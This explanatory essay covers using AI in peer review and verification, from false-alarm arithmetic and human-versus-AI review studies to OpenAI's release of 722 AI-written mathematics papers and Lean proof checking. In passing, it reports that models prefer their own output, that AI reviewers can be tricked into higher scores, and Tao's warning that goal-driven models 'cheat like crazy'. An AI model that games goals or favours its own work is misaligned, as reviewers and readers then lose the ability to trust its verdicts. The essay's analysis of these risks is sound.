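Screening with an AI saves a lot of time, but false alarms use up much of the saving. Suppose 5% of the 2,400 claims that the bus team receives each week are wrong, and an AI flags 90% of those errors along with 14% of the sound claims. The reviewers then have to check 108 real errors and 319 false alarms. At the team's average of 7.5 minutes a claim, this takes 53 hours, compared with 300 hours for checking every claim. The team has only 45 hours. If the AI flags 29% of the sound claims, the review takes 96 hours. The work fits into 45 hours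 only if the AI flags no more than about 11% of the sound claims.

A screen can also create new work. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology ran a language model over 2.6 million cancer studies to look for writing patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell scientific manuscripts. The model flagged more than 250,000 studies, and experts still have to review each one before drawing any conclusion, according to Gulf News' *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*. At an hour per paper, that review would occupy about 150 people for a year.

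Reviewers who see the AI's opinion first tend to follow it. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes an experiment in which 225 physicians read neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. When researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. A screening tool can reduce this effect by mixing flagged claims with randomly chosen unflagged ones, without telling the reviewer which are which. The reviewer then judges each claim on its merits, and the unflagged claims also give the team its random sample.

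Using AI for a second opinion keeps the human verdict independent but saves no time. The AI conference AAAI used a version of this method in 2026, adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. This works only if the human reviewers' opinions are their own, but at the journal *Organization Science*, a detector found some AI-generated text in nearly 40% of reviews, according to the newsletter Scalene.

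Letting the AI decide saves the most time, and some software projects have gradually started doing this without planning an audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source projects for AI research reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was below 30% for contributors whom the study classes as fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. It was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes in general than for other changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. How people work with agents may therefore matter more than whether they use AI.

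### Paid human reviews against AI reviews

King and Worthington (2026) compare AI with unusually good human reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Their institute at Harvard runs rapidPeer, which pays outside experts to comment on draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. The comparison covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

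Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews of each paper and rated the AI's review better in 100% of pairs. Three former journal editors preferred the AI's review 87% of the time, but they ranked only ten pairs, according to Times Higher Education. If each editor ranked all ten, they chose the AI's review 26 times out of 30. The true share could then be anywhere from about 70% to 95% if the judgments were independent, and the range would be wider because the editors all judged the same ten papers.

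The political scientist Musgrave thinks King and Worthington's paper claims too much. His best objection is that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the manuscripts, so a fluent review could beat a more perceptive one. King and Worthington say the overall ranking was based on the reviews alone, but they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They report that the AI made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and invented no sources. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judges simply liked AI prose, a test Musgrave wrongly says they didn't do.

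Musgrave's point about the scoring is harder to answer. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and the judges scored reviews on the same criteria. An AI that never gets tired will do well on that test, but a journal editor often needs a reviewer to find the one or two problems that decide whether a paper is sound. Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and it produced a pointed critique similar to his own. He concedes that this rather supports King and Worthington's premise.

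King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons, with mixed results. In a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The newer result probably largely reflects better models. But all three studies measure how good a review looks to a reader. King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which matters more for a team that sends reports to a transport department.

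### What 45 scientists thought of individual criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, evaluated each criticism in a review separately. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had agents based on three language models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. For each paper, they also picked the best and the worst human reviewer.

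| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct points mattered more. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically clear.

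That column gives shares, which don't reflect how many criticisms each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could submit at most five criticisms per paper, while a human review contained almost nine on average. The best human reviewers received 544 top ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wanted as many useful comments as possible would still have chosen the human reviewer, though one with little time might have preferred the AI.

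The scientists' comments explain the results better than the scores do. They praised the AI reviewers mostly for tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the code that came with a paper. One scientist reported being impressed that the AI had opened the code, which this scientist rarely does because it takes so long. In that case, the paper's central equation and its algorithm described the method differently, and no other reviewer had checked.

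The most common complaint was that the AI didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that collaborations at CERN keep this material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. An AI reviewer of the bus report might object that a tenth of the fleet stands idle, although any depot manager would know that those buses are spares.

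The AI reviewers also wrongly reported that things were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation for correcting it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' limited memory, since an agent that reads many files has to summarise the earlier ones and loses details. A team can easily deal with this by having a second agent search for the allegedly missing item before the objection reaches a person.

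Kim and colleagues' finding on correctness seems to contradict that of King and Worthington, whose AI made fewer incorrect claims than the humans did. King and Worthington used a newer model, and it read only a manuscript, while Kim and colleagues' agents also had to handle supplementary files and often hundreds of code files. The studies also used different standards of correctness, and correctness was somewhat uncertain even among specialists. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.28.

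Newer models are not always better reviewers. Kim and colleagues used the scientists' ratings to build an automated benchmark, which measures the share of a model's criticisms that are good and the share of good human criticisms that the model also raises. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had a higher share of good criticisms than GPT-5.2 (94% versus 89%) but raised fewer of the good human ones (27% versus 32%). The second measure excludes valid problems that no human noticed, so it understates what the models found.

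### The 2008 test, repeated

*Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment, published in 2008, with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. A team added nine major and five minor errors to each of three clinical trial reports. 607 reviewers took part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each report. On average, they found between 2.6 and about three of the nine major errors.

A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 language models and reported the results in the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026). The human reviewers' detection rate in the preprint was 27%, according to the Polish news site Interia. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. A review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes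 on average.

The comparison favours the models for several reasons. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error. A reviewer who finds faulty randomisation can reject the paper for that alone and may stop there, while a model goes on to list other errors. The models can also apply reporting standards that many researchers hadn't yet adopted in 2008. Finally, clinical trials follow strict rules, so an error in one is often a departure from a known checklist, and no such checklist exists for a report on bus fleets.

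The models' training data could also have included accounts of the original experiment, but this explains little of the result. Rust's team planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended, and the best score on those trials was 99%.

The other reasons also seem too small to close the gap. Even if asking for a complete list had doubled the human score, the reviewers would have found only 54% of the errors. But a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. When Rust's team gave the models papers without planted errors, the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases. Some of those faults may have been real, since the models also found papers in leading medical journals whose conclusions went beyond their results.

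### A million reviewed code changes

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI reviewers join ordinary software work, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: one with no AI reviewers, one with language models that only commented, and one with agents that could look up context and run tools.

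In two of the three groups of projects, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents reached a decision faster than human-only reviews. Quality didn't improve, and reviews by most combinations of people and AI showed more signs of poor reviewing than reviews by people alone. No combination beat human-only review on both speed and quality.

The measures of speed and quality both have problems, though. Zhong and colleagues define speed as days per thousand changed lines, so a change twice as large that waits equally long counts as twice as fast. Projects tended to use agents on larger changes, which makes the agents look faster than they were. They measure quality by the absence of six warning signs, called review smells, such as an empty description or a change of more than 500 lines. Another smell is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, so an AI that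 reviews everything triggers it however good its comments are. The study didn't count defects, so it can't show whether agents let more bugs through.

In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But the survey's data don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of coping with more code. This may be partly because someone still has to read the AI's comments and decide which to act on.

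### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A team might hope to solve the accuracy problem by adding more AI reviewers. But if two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, they jointly miss 1% when their misses are unrelated and 10% when they miss the same ones. In between, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, both miss 5.5%. For the 120 errors that the bus team receives in a week, perfect independence would leave about one, a correlation of 0.5 would leave between six and seven, and identical misses would leave 12.

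A mediocre second reviewer can be more useful than an excellent one if their mistakes overlap less with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first AI misses 10% of errors. Adding a second AI that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two AIs' misses, leaves 5.5% of errors undetected. Adding a person who misses 40%, independently of the first AI, leaves 4%.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap a lot. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the possible pairings of their comments, compared with 3% for two humans and 5% for a human and an AI. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the best human criticisms. If three AI reviewers' misses were independent, together they should have raised 1 − 0.637³, or 74%. They actually raised 59%, about as many as two independent reviewers would have. Not all of this overlap comes from similar training, because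 some problems are hard for anyone to see.

Replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms. If AIs had replaced all of them, the authors would have missed about half of the specific points the human reviewers made. So a person and an AI make a better pair of reviewers than two AIs, provided the person judges first.

When AI reviews code written by an AI agent, the reviewer and the author are often the same product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641 received an AI review. In 84% of those reviewed, the author and a reviewer were the same product. Reviewing the code in a fresh session may still catch slips missed in an earlier one, but it will probably miss misconceptions that come from training.

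A model can also be biased towards its own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to let an agent choose between its own draft and a colleague's, or decide whether a reviewer's correction improves its text. Using a different company's model as the judge, as King and Worthington did, removes the most direct form of this bias, but they cite evidence that models can prefer AI-written text in general.

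Authors can also exploit shared weaknesses. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can be tricked into giving higher scores. A trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool the next, but if the same model reviews every report, a trick that works once can work on all of them.

A team can estimate how much the errors missed by its AI overlap with those missed by a human reviewer by giving both the same seeded errors and having the reviewer work alone. If the AI misses four of 20 and the reviewer misses eight, both would miss the same 1.6 errors on average by chance. If the reviewer misses all four that the AI missed, the pair probably catches fewer errors than the team would expect from their separate results, although 20 seeded errors are too few to be sure.

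### Should people be the checkers?

Monperrus argues that people must not check what AI produces. He says review works only when the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds, and an AI can draft 50 papers while a careful reader evaluates one. Reviewers who fall behind burn out, cut corners and finally approve everything. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that AI should both produce the work and review it.

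People can't check every claim that AI agents produce, but they can estimate how reliable the agents are by checking a random sample. The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If a careful reviewer finds no errors in 60 random claims, the error share is probably below 5%, whether the agents produced 3,000 claims that week or three million. Because sampling doesn't catch every error, it is good enough for routine claims but far too weak for a figure that a major decision depends on, such as the number of buses a city is about to buy.

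Monperrus's proposal also doesn't address correlated error. If AI writes, reviews and approves reports, people learn about shared mistakes only from the consequences, unless someone outside that process checks a sample.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewers should run tests and give people the results. Many AI reviewers learn to write what a human reviewer would write, or to predict the score. The paper objects that human scores come from overworked people who rely on superficial signs of quality, so an AI that imitates them learns their blind spots. If a submission reports a 0.5% improvement on an image-recognition benchmark, an AI that imitates reviewers would praise the novelty and ask for more citations, while one designed to verify claims would rerun the experiment with different random seeds to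 see whether the improvement persists.

They describe four kinds of output: a map from each claim to its evidence, quick tests for common faults such as leaked test data, repeated runs that show how much a result varies, and stress tests under changed conditions. The map is similar to an evidence document. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) similarly proposed using language models as quality checkers that look for critical errors instead of writing reviews.

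You and colleagues support their case with a model of how closely scores follow the true quality of the work. A share *q* of submissions gets a proper check, which reveals the truth, and the rest get a hurried judgment with random error. If *v* is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true quality, their formula for the correlation between score and quality is

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *v*)

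Squaring (1 − *q*) is correct only if every score blends a check with a guess. If each report gets either a check or a guess, as the model is first described, the term should be (1 − *q*) × *v*. The bus team can properly check 22.5 of 60 reports, so *q* is 0.375. With *v* at 1, the corrected formula gives a correlation of 0.78. If automated tests doubled the number of properly checked reports, the correlation would rise to 0.89. More checking still helps under the corrected formula, so the argument holds. But the model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which many tests don't do.

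Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers at the 2026 ICML conference and rerun the experiments where possible, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% in only eight. Some of the claims they didn't reproduce may be wrong, but in other cases the agent may have failed, or the authors may not have published everything it needed. A successful rerun is therefore good evidence for a result, but a failed one is mostly useful for deciding what a person should check.

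An AI model's apparent errors can be worth investigating. When the chemist Sebastian Pios used a model to predict boiling points, its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, went back to the original papers and found that the errors were in the database.

A third position is that people must decide what counts as good work, however well AI checks it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who studies AI in peer review, finds that AI is excellent at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people. King, despite his results, asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what is good science. He and Worthington worry that AI reviews favour conventional ideas and could make research more uniform. Musgrave adds that a standard prompt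 would lock in whichever views dominated a field when someone wrote it.

Part of this position would hold even if AI reviewers never made a factual mistake. Whether a city should buy extra buses to cover ten very cold days a year depends on how it weighs cost against cancelled services, and the people accountable for that choice have to make it. The rest of the position depends on evidence that could change, since models may learn what is normal in particle physics and may stop preferring their own drafts.

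King and Worthington's proposal for journals would keep a person in charge of the decision while removing most of the routine reading. Authors would submit their paper with an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt and their response to that review. An editor would judge these materials, perhaps with another AI review from a private prompt, and ask for a human review only when necessary. The private prompt makes it harder for authors to tailor their paper to the AI reviewer. But the editor sees the AI's opinion before forming one, so the automation bias found in Hudes's physicians could also appear here.

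### Which tasks to hand over

The evidence supports giving AI the parts of review where somebody can confirm the answer cheaply, and the parts that people tend to skip.

| Task | Evidence for handing it over | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code, rerunning it and comparing it with the text | The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study praised it, and few reviewers have time for it | Looks into the failures |
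| Checking for known types of fault, such as errors in statistics or trial design | The best models found almost all planted errors in trial reports | Dismisses false alarms and judges how serious each fault is |
| Giving a second opinion on claims that matter | 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and about 82% of those were correct | Gives a verdict first, then settles disagreements |
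| Screening routine claims | AI is fast and finds many errors, but nobody has measured its false alarms on ordinary research reports | Checks the flags and a random sample of the rest |

A team should test an AI on the team's own old reports before relying on it to clear claims that no person will read. High scores on reviewing clinical trials are weak evidence that an AI can review reports on bus fleets. For important claims, the AI should supply a calculation, quotation or test result that a human reviewer can inspect, since approval alone is hard to check.

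People should still decide what matters to the reader, whether an objection is reasonable in the field, and whether to act on a conclusion when acting would be expensive. In the bus report, an AI can recompute how many routes exceed the winter range and look for trials that contradict that range. The depot manager should decide whether drivers could swap buses at midday, and the department should decide whether to place the order.

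The choice of AI reviewer also affects the verdict. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave identical excerpts to several AI products and got different verdicts on whether the text needed revision. Someone should therefore look at the concern stated in a flag before deciding whether to rewrite. The evidence document should record the model and instructions behind each AI verdict, and the team should repeat its tests whenever either changes.

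## Checking OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

An AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a claim is right. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide much stronger evidence by confirming every step of an argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI used GitHub to publish 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which showed how much work proof checkers still leave for people.

### What OpenAI had checked

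The manuscripts form 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n* to some power steps, and another paper lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) cites a count of 90 solutions to the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

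The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The post says "many" of the proofs have been formalised, meaning translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It promises more formalised proofs but doesn't say what proportion are done. By contrast, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported a Lean proof for each of the ten results OpenAI had released earlier, in August.

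The model that wrote the other papers seems to have done much of the checking itself. Mowshowitz notes that its reasoning records show a lot of effort spent on verification. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems, and promised to fix them quickly.

OpenAI had also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who work under the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI advised on how to publish the results but didn't endorse them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* mistakenly described the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs.

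OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems. This helps a reviewer judge the papers that have no Lean proofs, because each failed attempt could have produced a wrong proof that passed the model's checks. Suppose the model solved 360 of the problems and its checks passed 1% of the other 3,640 attempts. The release would then contain about 36 wrong results, about one in eleven of its results. If the checks passed only 0.1%, there would be about four.

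The model's instructions may have made such mistakes more likely. Mowshowitz quotes a line telling the model that it was meant to fully resolve the problem even if it was "open". The mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI models given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it.

### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that Lean is based on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a mathematical statement as a type in a programming language and a proof as a program of that type. For example, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even becomes the statement that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof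 has to supply *k* = *m* + *n* and show that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). Lean checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if a step is missing, even one that looks obvious to a person.

Mathematicians needed such a tool before AI started writing proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* couldn't certify the proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer certify it.

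A complete Lean proof establishes the formal statement, so nobody needs to referee the argument for correctness. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A formal version of a research problem can contain a similar contradiction that is much harder to see. It can also define an object too narrowly, so that the theorem is true but easier than the open problem.

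People can do this check much faster than they can referee a paper. The ten results from August filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip most of those pages and read the ten formal statements and the definitions they rely on. Many people have already used the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but a new definition needs to be read as closely as a proof. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people likewise review each new problem, and a program called comparator checks the solutions.

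A Lean file can also assume a result instead of proving it. Some papers are formalised except for standard theorems, which the file assumes. Lean then confirms that the conclusion follows from those theorems, and the reader has to know which theorems the file assumes.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or whether a proof cites its sources. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that AI systems have several times "solved" one that already had a published solution. Lean will also accept a correct proof built on someone else's uncredited idea. To catch either problem, a reviewer has to know the literature or search it.

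### One sign error, three withdrawals

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, which would have caught this kind of error. One of them, on a question in algebraic geometry, is dated 18 September, so its flaw apparently went unnoticed at OpenAI for almost three weeks before coming to light within a day of publication.

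OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts in this first round of corrections. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, so a mathematician who has already cited a paper can see what changed.

The three withdrawals show why a reviewer should know which papers depend on which before choosing what to read. Suppose each of the three takes a specialist 20 hours. A specialist who starts with one of the two dependent papers might take the construction on trust, find no other errors and approve a paper that is wrong. A specialist who starts with the paper that contains the error can find it in the same 20 hours and reject all three.

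More generally, a reviewer can rank papers by

*p* × (1 + *k*) / *t*

where *p* is the chance that the paper contains a serious error, *k* is the number of other papers that would fail with it, and *t* is the time needed to check it. A paper with two dependents deserves the same priority as an isolated paper that is three times as likely to be wrong. This is the sorting by damage that the bus team used, with the damage counted in papers.

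A complete Lean proof brings *p* close to zero once someone has checked the statement. The papers to read first are therefore the ones that many others use and that have no such proof. A paper that depends on another may need attention even if it has its own Lean proof. If its Lean file assumed the faulty construction without proving it, Lean would have accepted the file, but the theorem would still be unproved.

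The families are a starting point for estimating *k*, but a reviewer also needs to know how the papers in each family are related. If the main result fails, its consequences fail too, but an alternative proof can survive an error in the first proof. An alternative proof also gives the result some support, though less than a proof by someone else would, because the same model wrote both. Papers outside the repository count too. When hundreds of mathematicians signed a declaration on AI in June 2026, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg warned that errors would spread as new results built on faulty ones, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

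After the withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now. That argument is fair for the famous results, which attract the keenest readers, but weaker for a paper that only a few specialists can follow and that perhaps none of them has opened.

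The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the 722 papers, but all three came from one mistake, and the error rate depends on how many papers without Lean proofs someone has read closely. If we count the mistake once, the rate would be about 3% if specialists had read 30 such papers when it surfaced, and 0.3% if they had read 300. OpenAI could make its corrections much more informative by recording next to each paper who has read it and how far they got.

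### Thirty mathematicians for ten problems

First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, gives some idea of what close reading takes. Its organisers collected problems that mathematicians had solved privately but never published, so no model could look up the answers. In the first round, early in 2026, AI solved about six to eight of ten problems, but nobody graded the attempts formally. OpenAI took part and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review.

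The organisers were stricter in the second round. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to judge 39 solutions from four AI systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution. A few solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions and others failed. In one case the model took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees.

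At the same ratio of people to papers, checking OpenAI's release would take about 555 mathematicians, or 286 if they read only one paper from each family. This comparison is very rough, because hours matter more than headcount and the papers vary in length. But First Proof was probably easier to check, because each problem came from an expert who already had a solution. The referees therefore knew what a correct answer could look like, whereas referees checking a proof of an open problem have no existing solution to guide them.

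AI proofs can also be slow to read. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and member of AGMAI, told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort" to convince yourself that an AI's argument is right, partly because it doesn't write the way mathematicians do. Tao adds that referees can no longer rely on bad writing as a warning sign. Terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too and emphasise the wrong things, but AI writes convincingly whether it is right or wrong.

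### Generating, verifying and digesting

Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying that it is correct and digesting it. Digesting a proof means working out why the result is true, how it fits with the rest of mathematics and what else the method could do.

In March 2026, Tao said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless and that verification had become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Formalisation moves the bottleneck again, because AI tools can also translate AI-generated proofs into Lean. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem in January, another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed its minor errors. Once software both generates and verifies proofs, most of the work left for people is digesting them.

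A mathematician who finds a proof by hand digests much of it along the way. The work builds expertise, turns up new questions and shows which approaches fail. An AI proof usually comes with none of these benefits. Tao doesn't want AI models to imitate ordinary papers. He compares such imitation to fitting cars to streets designed for people, and suggests that machines could instead build libraries of rough proofs for people to refine.

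How much this matters depends on what someone wants from a theorem. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always works can rely on a Lean proof that nobody understands, but a mathematician who wants to extend the method needs to understand the proof. Digesting a proof also helps with the checks that Lean doesn't do, since someone who understands the argument is much more likely to notice that the formal statement is too weak or that the main idea comes from an older paper.

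### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI formed in September after OpenAI approached some of its members about setting up an external advisory board. They decided to create an independent group instead. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its members receive no money and can speak freely in public as long as they keep confidences. The group has no power over what any company does.

It asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, treats papers differently according to whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, journal and talks is enough. If nobody does, the AI lab takes on extra duties:

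| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, ideally with comments | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted ones |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of each paper | Formalised many and promised more |
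| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, and the time and cost for each result | Gave average computing time and ten reasoning summaries, but neither the model's name nor, on release day, the prompts |
| Report how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems |
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
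| Pay for human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding what to fund | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did the most on requests it could meet by running more computation or publishing numbers it already had, and the least on citations and exposition, which readers need to check whether results are new and properly credited. AGMAI had anticipated that current models might not write citations or exposition to a mathematician's standard, but it still expected labs to do their best before passing the work to others.

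On the evening of the release, AGMAI called it the beginning of human understanding, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

### The objections, and OpenAI's case

Two days later, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, issued the sharpest criticism. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, quotes its statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its complaint is about who decides what mathematics is for and who has to deal with the results, so it would apply even if every paper were correct.

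The Leiden Declaration had raised similar concerns in June. Sixteen researchers drafted it over eight months, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It warns that AI produces plausible but unreliable proofs, which put growing pressure on reviewers, and that models often fail to cite the work they draw on. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the declaration also objects to companies announcing results "on market timelines" instead of at the pace of human review. Fully formalising a paper in Lean addresses the concern about unreliable proofs, but not the others.

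In September, 25 leading mathematicians argued in an open letter that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

Bryna Kra of Northwestern University was one of about 40 mathematicians who met OpenAI in August. She recalls that they urged the company to publish papers explaining its results, and she thinks it didn't follow the advice, according to *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*.

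OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work. A Lean proof can't verify it, because the proof would be equally valid if the model had received hints from people.

OpenAI says it wants to give scientists these capabilities directly, and that it has to keep testing unreleased models on mathematics to build the tools and release them responsibly. It also promised to act on feedback. Its argument explains why it tests its models, but not why mathematicians had to receive everything on one day.

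Holding results back can waste researchers' time, however. In September, OpenAI had announced more than 100 solutions without naming the problems, so a researcher could have spent weeks on a question that OpenAI had already settled. Mathematicians also complained that they couldn't verify anything. AGMAI itself wanted significant results out as soon as possible. A lab can publish quickly without expecting people to read everything at once, but then it should say which papers most need reading.

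### Where people's time should go

Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to referee one of these papers, but only four to check a formal statement and its definitions. Refereeing all 722 would take 28,880 hours. If half of them had complete Lean proofs, the total would fall to 15,884 hours, and if all did, to 2,888. These times are invented, but formalising saves substantial expert time as long as statements are much quicker to check than proofs. A lab should formalise as much as it can before it asks mathematicians to read, because this uses computing time in place of mathematicians' time, which is the scarcest resource.

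In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao offers the rule of thumb that the amount of automation people can use before it turns into slop is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is. By that rule, a lab can reasonably publish hundreds of papers with Lean proofs at once, but should publish papers without them much more slowly.

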